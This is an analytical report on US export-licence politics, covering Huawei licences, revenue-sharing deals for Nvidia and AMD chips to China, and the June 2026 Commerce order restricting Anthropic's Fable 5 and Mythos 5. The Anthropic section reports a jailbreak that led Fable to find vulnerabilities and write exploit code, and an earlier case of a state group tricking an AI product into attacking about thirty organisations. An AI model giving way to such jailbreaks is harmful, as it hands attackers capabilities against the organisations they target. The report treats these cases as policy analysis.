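In the six-year total, BIS approved two-thirds of the applications, but the ones it turned away accounted for most of the money. Critics who think BIS was lax can cite the first figure and defenders can cite the second, but neither measures how risky the approved items were.

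The dollar values are exporters' estimates of what they might ship over a licence's usual four-year life, and many never ship that much. Huawei said it spent $11 billion on American technology in all of 2018, whereas BIS approved $61 billion of licences for it in those five months. After August 2020 the totals also included foreign-made goods, among them office furniture and exercise equipment. They also included some goods that Huawei would never receive, such as test equipment that another manufacturer would use while making a product for Huawei. Price is also a poor guide to danger, since a large order of touchscreens can cost far more than a small order of specialised radio parts.

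The approval rate is hard to interpret for a different reason, since exporters choose what to apply for. If a strict policy discourages them from requesting anything sensitive, officials will see mostly harmless applications and approve most of them. A lax policy can produce the same rate by letting sensitive items through. Returned applications add to the difficulty. Foley Hoag suggests that some exporters may have asked for theirs back when they saw that BIS was opposed.

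The choice of dates also affects the totals. Euronews, citing a Commerce document seen by Reuters, put the licences denied in January 2021 at $119 billion, but the figures that McCaul released include only two denials, worth $57 million. Foley Hoag describes the 169 applications as those received during the period. Most of the January refusals concerned applications that had been waiting for months, so many were probably received too early to be counted.

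When McCaul released the figures, BIS warned that "an arbitrary snapshot in time risks politicizing the licensing process", according to Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*. The figures were a snapshot, as BIS said, but outsiders had nothing more because the law keeps individual licensing decisions confidential. BIS later cited furniture and touchpads as examples of approved goods, but it chose those examples itself, so they don't show how risky the approvals were overall. Officials had also licensed Intel to sell Huawei processors for its laptops. To judge the risk, an outsider would need to know how many approvals were for items like the processors and what the departments said about them.

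### The halt and the revocations

In late January 2023, news organisations reported that BIS had stopped granting licences for exports to Huawei. Until then, BIS had approved some items for 4G, Wi-Fi and cloud computing. Officials had also stopped renewing existing licences, according to two anonymous people cited in AppleMagazine's *US Blocks Export License Renewals for China's Huawei*. In *Biden Administration No Longer Approving Export Licenses to Chinese Tech Giant Huawei*, Morgan, Leach and colleagues (2023) advised suppliers to expect BIS to refuse most or all applications.

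BIS did not announce a new policy. Four weeks after the first reports, its under secretary told Congress that the policy was still "under assessment". The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023), now chaired by McCaul, wrote to ask whether BIS had halted new licences and, if so, when. BIS has since maintained that its review policy for every listed party is public, which is hard to reconcile with this episode. In February 2023, an exporter could conclude from the 2020 rule that officials would consider a 4G chip on its merits, when they had reportedly stopped approving such chips.

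In April 2024 Huawei launched a laptop with a new Intel processor designed for AI tasks, and Republican lawmakers complained. The following month the Commerce Department revoked existing licences held by companies including Intel and Qualcomm, according to anonymous sources cited in *US revokes Intel, Qualcomm's export licenses to sell to China's Huawei* (Alper, Potkin and Shepardson, 2024). The Trump administration had issued the Intel licence in 2020. The department cited a "constantly changing threat environment and technological landscape", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *US revokes export licenses that allowed Intel and Qualcomm to sell chips* (2024).

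That explanation deserves to be taken seriously. Officials had drawn a technical line in 2020, and it became outdated as laptop processors grew more capable while the licence stayed in force. In August 2023 Huawei surprised the industry with a phone containing an advanced chip that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made despite American restrictions on both companies. Huawei's phone sales rose 64% in the first six weeks of 2024 compared with a year earlier, and critics argued that the licences had contributed to its recovery. Officials would have been doing their job badly if they had ignored these developments to keep their policy constant.

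The explanation fits 2024 better than 2023, because the reported halt in 2023 came seven months before the phone. Officials may have had intelligence about Huawei's progress. They had also become more worried about Chinese computing in general, and had restricted exports of advanced chips to all of China in October 2022. Both are reasonable grounds for a stricter policy, but BIS did not publicly connect either to 4G chips for Huawei.

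It is harder to say whether security justified revoking Qualcomm's licence. The licence covered older 4G phone chips, which had not become more dangerous since 2020, and by 2024 Huawei had a 5G chip of its own. Cutting off the 4G chips would do little to limit Huawei's technical abilities, although it might limit its income. That is a security reason if Huawei itself is the danger, because anything that helps it prosper then adds to the risk, including 4G chips and perhaps even office furniture, but the revocation needs some other justification if the danger lies in what particular items can do. The government has acted on both views at different times without settling on one, and suppliers have had to guess which would apply.

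Even if Huawei itself is the danger, refusing licenses may not help. *Backfire* (2025), a report from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that the controls ended up helping Huawei, which had prepared for them for years and had Chinese government support. It estimates that American firms lost more than $33 billion in sales between 2021 and 2024.

Congressional pressure is the other obvious explanation for the revocations, which came only a few weeks after the laptop launch. But the lawmakers were complaining about a real product with a more powerful chip, so political pressure and a reassessment of risk would have led to the same decision at about the same time.

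### Huawei's position in 2026

Huawei is still on the Entity List, but the public record does not show which review policy officials now apply to it in practice. BIS granted 16 new licences for all listed companies in the last nine months of 2025, so Huawei's suppliers received at most 16 in that period.

The bureau continues to enforce the 2020 rule on foreign-made items. In June 2026 it fined the German company Bosch about $36 million because two subsidiaries had supplied Huawei with sensors and automotive software without American licences, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The bureau found that Bosch's small compliance team lacked the expertise to deal with the rule.

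Trade talks have meanwhile limited the listing's reach. By August 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had listed 153 Huawei entities by name. The ownership rule that BIS suspended in 2025 would have automatically covered Huawei's other majority-owned subsidiaries. In November 2026 BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

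Unlike Huawei, some Chinese companies have so far stayed off the Entity List. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The listing criteria require specific facts that give reasonable cause to believe a company threatens American security or foreign policy interests. If the panel applied those criteria, the administration put diplomacy ahead of its own officials' judgement about risk.

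## Nvidia and AMD chips for China: licences as terms of a deal

BIS repeatedly changed how it treated one buyer, Huawei. In 2025 the US government began to do the same with one type of item, the AI chips that Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD sell in China. In April it stopped sales of a deliberately weakened Nvidia chip, in July it promised to allow them again, and in December it allowed sales of a chip several times as powerful. Twice that year it asked for a share of the revenue.

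### The H20 in 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. The message had the same effect as an is-informed letter. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay just inside existing export limits. Six days later the Commerce Department confirmed the requirement and applied it to AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips as well (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). Nvidia said the government was worried that Chinese buyers might use the H20 in a supercomputer.

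This was a reasonable security argument. The H20 does arithmetic more slowly than Nvidia's other AI chips, but it exchanges data with memory and other chips very fast, which makes it useful in a supercomputer. The United States had restricted chips for Chinese supercomputers since 2022. Nellis and Freifeld report that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that the Chinese internet company Tencent was probably already violating those restrictions, because it had put H20s into a site used for training a large model. The new requirement also led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025).

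On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the next day that the change was part of a deal with China over rare-earth magnets, and he played down the H20 as Nvidia's fourth-best chip. But it was the same chip that had worried officials in April, and the government published no new finding about Chinese supercomputers. The reversal therefore shows the first two signs of politicization, because the decision changed while the facts did not and it was tied to an unrelated concession.

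On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China in return for export licences, and said that he had first asked for 20%. Whether Nvidia paid 15% or 20% made no difference to what a Chinese buyer could do with an H20. Officials can also negotiate security conditions, such as how many inspections a buyer must accept, but agreeing to fewer inspections increases the risk.

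The arrangement raised very little money. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October. A 15 per cent share of that would be about $7.5 million.

### The affiliates rule

On 30 September 2025, BIS published its affiliates rule, which extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The rule had a plausible security purpose, since a listed firm could otherwise buy through an unlisted subsidiary. Nine days later China announced broad controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened new tariffs of 100%. The two presidents met in South Korea on 30 October, and both governments then suspended their new export measures for a year.

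In November 2026 the United States and China each renewed a suspension for two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended its stay of the affiliates rule to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason, and noted that it had not considered the public comments on the rule. China extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities for the same period. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry said its extension implemented an agreement from the two sides' eighth round of trade consultations. The matching dates and the lack of a stated security reason make the American extension about as clear a case of bargaining as the public record contains.

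### The H200 and its conditions

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could ship its H200 to "approved customers" in China if the United States received 25% of the sales. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20, with a total processing performance of about 15,800 compared with about 2,400. American rules use this measure for AI chips, and it is roughly a chip's operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with.

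The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a memory speed limit, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Applications that do not meet the rule's conditions still face a presumption of denial.

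Several of the conditions protect American customers. The exporter must certify that its Chinese sales will not delay any American order or use factory capacity needed to make chips for American users. For each product, it may ship China and Macau at most half the total processing performance it has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped two million H200s to American customers, it could ship up to one million to China and Macau.

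The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological uses, and that no company on the Entity List is involved or will get remote access. The buyer has to screen its own cloud customers, and the exporter has to name those from China, Russia, Iran and several other places. If the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its customers may pass the parameters of a model trained on them to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment.

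These conditions do address risk, and a deal with no other conditions would not be politicized. Their weakness is that the laboratory can measure a chip's speed but not establish who will use it, and BIS depends on statements that the exporter collects from the buyer. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant statements, but it checks very few foreign users before it issues a licence.

The rule also treats similar cases differently. BIS kept the presumption of denial for a Chinese company's operations in other countries, so Alibaba could get case-by-case review for a data centre in Shanghai but not for one in Malaysia. BIS did not explain the difference. It may have wanted to keep the limit on total sales effective, since that counts only chips sent to China and Macau. But Alibaba seems unlikely to be a safer user of the same chip in China, where American officials have less access.

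### Charging for permission

American law makes it hard for the government to sell an export licence. The Constitution forbids taxes and duties on exports, and the U.S. Code forbids fees for handling an application. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo and did not fairly match the services exporters used. A 15% share of revenue is also based on value, and it pays for no service.

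Nvidia and AMD agreed to the August arrangement to get licences that only the government could grant, so their agreement is a weak argument for calling it a contract rather than a tax. They were also the obvious parties to challenge the payment in court, but they had little reason to do so while they wanted the licences.

The government found a safer way to collect money on the H200. The January rule does not mention a payment, but the day before it took effect, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips not intended for use in the United States (White & Case, *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, 2026). The tariff and the licensing rule use the same performance thresholds, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Nvidia's chips are made mostly in Taiwan, but only exports from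 the United States qualify for case-by-case review. A chip bound for China therefore has to enter the United States for its laboratory test, and the government can collect the 25% tariff at the border.

The Constitution allows duties on imports, so this version is much easier to defend. A critic could still argue that a tariff on chips about to be re-exported is in substance an export tax. Because of the tariff, the testing requirement now serves both security and revenue, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose mattered more to the people who wrote it.

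### The records released in November 2026

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee used its power under the 2018 Act to publish confidential licensing files in the national interest, which showed the public how BIS had applied the new policy. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), and BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about 26%. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026.

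Four of the approved buyers are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of all approved chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All four | 272,000 | 30.9% |
| Other buyers | 607,868 | 69.1% |

The overall approval rate is weak evidence of how careful BIS was, because exporters decide how much to ask for and had a reason to ask for a lot. On 19 December 2025, before BIS had published any conditions, Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. Some of the chips that BIS had not approved by May may also have been in applications still pending. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, did take the rate as a sign that officials were not approving everything they received.

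The share going to alleged military companies is a more serious matter. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said it raised doubts about whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the national security risks. In the department's favour, the Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Bloomberg Law, which Inquisitr cites. The list also mainly restricts Pentagon purchasing and does not ban exports, and it defines military companies more broadly than the January rule defines the military end users it excludes.

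Neither point does much to explain the approval for Tencent. The Pentagon had listed it as a military company since January 2025, yet BIS approved 150,000 advanced chips for it, more than for the other three companies together. BIS may have had good evidence that Tencent would use the chips for games and advertising, but it has not published any.

Mast also described two of the smaller firms in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, as fake companies and suspected fronts for smuggling. The New York Times had reported that they had empty offices and connections to companies under sanctions. Nvidia and AMD nevertheless rated the risk of diversion as low in every application. Mast did not say that BIS had approved sales to the two firms, but said he would be very concerned if it had.

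### Pressure to approve

The approvals may not have followed the usual course. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

In its public replies to the November disclosure, the department defended the process but did not address this account. A BIS spokesperson said that several agencies are consulted on licensing decisions and that Congress had also received information about denials. In a statement quoted in *House panel releases records* (2026), published by the automated news site J News Network, the department also said that its approach followed the January rule, which it described as adding "significant additional national security-related requirements". Nvidia said the review and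 licensing process had taken more than half a year.

Nvidia's figure cannot cover all of the approvals, because the records end in May, about five months after Trump's announcement. Five months is longer than BIS's average wait in 2025, so the timing alone does not show a rush. An under secretary may also properly tell staff to hurry. It would be a problem if staff skipped checks or dropped objections to meet the demand, but the released approval totals do not show whether they did.

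### What Beijing allowed

An American licence did not guarantee a sale. By May 2026 BIS had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including ByteDance and JD.com, but none had received a chip. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported that Beijing had told its technology companies to wait. Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, joined Trump's trip to Beijing to try to break the deadlock. In July Kessler told the House committee that exports so far were minimal. The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* also carried a Reuters report that BIS had approved more buyers, including a unit of ZTE, which admitted in 2017 to illegal shipments to Iran.

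ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries of H200 chips in August, after Beijing began granting import licences case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. The American rule still presumed denial for Chinese companies' data centres in most other places, which left Hong Kong, but Hong Kong did not have enough electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

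Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported in November. If the chips cost around $30,000 each, that was about 80,000 chips, or less than a tenth of the number approved by May. The government's quarter share of the H200 sales was $600 million, far more than it earned from the H20 but only a small part of what the approvals could have brought in.

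### The position in December 2026

The January rule is still in force, so an exporter can apply to sell H200s to China and expect case-by-case review, although Nvidia has stopped shipping them. BIS still does not allow sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips to China. The affiliates rule is suspended until 10 January.

Meanwhile the government has tightened the rules on computing outside China. In May BIS issued guidance that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, and said this had been required since 2023. A new rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. It also adds a licence requirement for sending such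 chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which unusually describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The Treasury is not one of the four departments that review licences, and its secretary led the 2025 trade talks with China. The wording could mean that the White House had lost confidence in the Commerce Department, or that BIS did not want responsibility for the rule. Either way, the departments that normally review licences did not lead on one of the year's most important export controls.

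Congress is now investigating. Huang, who has since left Nvidia, answered questions from House committees on 1 and 3 December, and Lutnick is due to testify before a Senate committee on 17 December, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Testimony Broadens Scrutiny of Nvidia's China-Related Chip Risks* (2026). The criticism comes from both parties. Mast is a Republican, and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on his committee, said BIS seemed to have approved the licences "with little scrutiny".

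### Payment and risk

Critics of the revenue shares argue that a payment cannot make a dangerous sale safe. They are right about this, because a chip works the same whether or not the Treasury receives a share of its price. It is less clear whether the government would have approved the sales on the security terms alone. No new security terms for the H20 appeared between April and August 2025, so the concessions are the only visible explanation for the change. The H200 sales had substantial security terms, but Trump announced the 25% share five weeks before BIS published them.

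A revenue share also gives the government a reason to approve more sales, which is an odd incentive for an authority whose job includes refusing them. At $30,000 each, the 879,868 approved chips would have sold for about $26 billion, and the government's share would have been about $6.6 billion. That is small relative to the federal budget and probably did not sway any licensing officer.

Defenders reply that selling to China serves security in the long run. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) quotes Kessler as saying that controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". On this view, Chinese developers who build on American chips will remain dependent on them, and the revenue will pay for American research. According to Fortune (2025), Huang had long argued that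 export controls would encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market.

Huang's prediction has held up fairly well, since Chinese chipmakers did grow under the controls. But resuming sales would not necessarily restore China's dependence on American chips. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, delayed the H200 for months and then limited how many could enter the mainland, while domestic chips took over much of the market. This could be evidence for the defenders, because Beijing would have little reason to resist American chips so firmly if it did not fear relying on them. Even so, a policy of making China dependent needs China's cooperation, which the United States mostly did not get.

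The other security defence is that the chips were not the best available. This is true of both, and with the H200, Chinese buyers stayed at least one generation behind. But a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so Alibaba's 75,000 chips, running at a third of their top speed, could do all the computation behind DeepSeek-R1 in about two days.

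The defence also fits badly with what the government did in April 2025. Officials judged the H20 too dangerous to sell without a licence, yet eight months later they were ready to approve a chip with more than six times its processing performance. Kessler said that controls should evolve with technology, which is sensible in general, but Nvidia was already selling Blackwell chips in large numbers in April, and the best American chips had not advanced enough by December to explain so large a change. The simplest explanation is that the government had changed its policy towards trade with China, perhaps legitimately, and had not reassessed the chip.

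### The case for bargaining with licences

There is a respectable argument for treating licences as something to trade. A government in a dispute with China needs measures it can offer to lift, and few matter as much to Beijing as controls on advanced technology. China uses its own controls the same way. In 2025, its limits on rare earths threatened American manufacturers of cars and weapons. If the United States could restore the supply of magnets for fighter aircraft by selling a weakened chip, the country might be safer on balance, even though the chip would be no less dangerous. A licensing officer looking at one application cannot make that trade-off, so it makes sense for a president to make it.

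This is still politicization, because the decision does not depend on the risk of the sale. It shows that a politicized decision can be good for security overall, as long as the concession is real and worth more than the control.

China's concessions in 2025 were real, but they mostly restored trade that it had recently cut off. It agreed to resume some rare-earth sales when the United States lifted its restriction on chip-design software, and in November it suspended controls that it had announced in October, only nine days after the affiliates rule. The United States gave up a measure that it had a security reason to keep, and in return got roughly the supply it had before the dispute. The truce has also become shorter, from a year under the first suspension to two months under the second.

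Bargaining with China explains the decision to allow H200 sales less well than the H20 decision. The government announced no Chinese concession in return, only a payment from the American side of the sale. If Trump meant the H200 as an offer to Beijing, Beijing's response suggests it did not value the offer highly.

Trading controls away also gives the other side a reason to make further threats. China learned in the autumn of 2025 that threatening rare-earth supplies could get an American security rule suspended within weeks. The effect extends to controls that the United States has not yet imposed. In 2026 the administration held back additions to the Entity List, including DeepSeek, to protect the truce.

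## The June 2026 licence order on Anthropic's models

The limits on Nvidia's chips do not cover a model that an American company has already trained and offers over the internet. In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration tried to close part of that gap with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework put export controls on the unpublished weights (numerical parameters) of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

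According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the framework also sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under arms embargoes got almost none, and the rest faced caps on the computing power they could import. Some allies in the middle tier objected. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. It did not replace the framework, so the government had no published threshold to apply when it next restricted a model.

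### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic, an American AI developer, released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend software against hackers. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a "jailbreak", a way round some of those safeguards. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

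Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that President Trump personally authorised the restriction that followed. According to Fortune (2026), the administration gave Anthropic an ultimatum on 12 June, after Jassy and Bessent had spoken by phone. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says that officials asked the company to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it refused.

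At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that it threatened criminal and civil penalties. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered a customer in Toronto and an engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's own offices.

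Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and no reliable way to check its users' nationality. It switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not bar from using them. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter did not specify what evidence he had. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak.

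### Whether using a model is an export

The letter cited two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave BIS some factual basis for finding such a risk. But the order applied worldwide, even though the regulation concerns particular countries.

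A more basic difficulty is that someone who types a question into Fable and reads the answer never receives the model. BIS told companies in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power.

Commerce could answer that access amounts to a slow transfer of the model, because foreign developers can use its replies to train a copy. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, finds this argument weak because a similar one already fails for ordinary programs. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the finished version, but under the regulations, giving the finished version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export.

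Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) gives a better argument for Commerce. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's instructions for carrying out a cyberattack might count as technology. This would justify controlling dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Fable's safeguards could not block those answers. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order, and Commerce withdrew it a week later.

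The order also bypassed the departments that review ordinary licences. Jeffrey Kessler, BIS's under secretary, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that an is-informed letter did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The regulation may not require a review, but the Act's section on emerging technologies has its own procedure. Two Democratic and two Republican House members had already sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asking whether he had followed that section's interagency and public notice steps. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, which no published rule specified.

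### The security case

Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 is the best evidence for the government. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says the model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Officials also had a precedent for a foreign government misusing the company's models. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked an earlier Anthropic product into attacking about thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The White House may also have suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos, though the news site Semafor attributed this to a single anonymous source (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

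There was also a case for acting quickly, because hundreds of millions of people could use Fable and a public notice explaining the concern would have alerted all of them to a jailbreak.

The severity of the jailbreak is still disputed. Sacks said it made a cyberweapon operable. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, Amazon's method gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other public models. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

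The comparison is inconclusive because Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. A gap in a weak model's safeguards exposes only weak abilities, while a gap in Fable's might be a first step towards the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of abilities. A cautious official could reasonably want to stop distribution until engineers understood the first gap. But this reasoning has no natural limit, because every developer's safeguards have gaps. Anthropic argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases of the most advanced models.

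Kessler told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. For the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This casts some doubt on Kessler's account, unless the researchers reached their view of the original safeguards only after the order. The government has not published the evaluation.

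### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners, and to their foreign employees and its own. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed restricted, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first. This made sense on security grounds, since officials knew who would use Mythos, while anyone could sign up for Fable.

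Lutnick withdrew the order entirely on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after an 18-day absence. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and some of its computing power for government tests and research.

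Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of the diversion risks. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. But the known concessions all relate to the danger the order was meant to address. In this respect the case looks much less political than the H20 deal, in which the government asked for a share of revenue.

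### Allies and competitors

Critics objected first to the lack of notice. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If the company did refuse a reasonable request, it bears some responsibility for what followed, but its customers lost the models within hours even though they had refused nothing. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no trusted process for evaluating such models and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. A licence requirement for new customers only, or a deadline of a few days, would have been a milder first step.

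Allies had a particular grievance because the order treated their citizens the same as China's. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the cutoff gave firms and public bodies in those countries no time to prepare, and that their contracts offered no remedy. Some had built Fable into their daily operations. Woodward and Rogoyski also report that France's president publicly warned that Europe could not rely on models that might disappear overnight. The release to trusted partners had gone to American organisations, and at the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating to restore Mythos to its international partners, who had used it to defend their own systems.

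Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. The evidence favours this view, since Americans also lost access and the government mentioned no dispute with Europe in its explanations. But an accidental cutoff is nearly as bad as a deliberate one for a European bank or hospital deciding which model to rely on. The CEPA think tank says European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, including Chinese developers whose weights anyone can download and keep. The administration had defended chip sales to China as a way to keep foreign developers dependent on American technology, but the June order gave friendly countries a reason to avoid that dependence.

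The third complaint was that the government had singled out one company. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked it to lift the restrictions. If Anthropic's comparison is correct, officials restricted Fable but not other models that could do the same things, which is the third sign of politicization.

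OpenAI also had to limit who could use a new model. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI received this request before its general release, whereas Anthropic received an order three days after its own. The administration can attribute the difference to Anthropic's alleged refusal, but a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release. Outsiders cannot tell how similar the cases were without the evaluations of both models.

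### The Pentagon's blacklisting of the same company

People suspected a political motive largely because of an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In letters dated 3 March 2026, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which bars its products from defence work. It had never done this to an American company before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

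The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each in a different court. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the designation under the first statute was unconstitutional retaliation based on an "empty invocation of national security". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second by two to one.

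The appeals court had to decide what counts as a supply-chain risk. The statute covers sabotage, maliciously introduced functions and other ways to "manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that this language referred to hostile acts. The majority held that motive was irrelevant and that the department could reasonably fear the company would alter Claude so that it would not perform military tasks. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant nefarious actors who use deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a technology industry association's critique, warns that ordinary licensing terms could now make a contractor a security risk.

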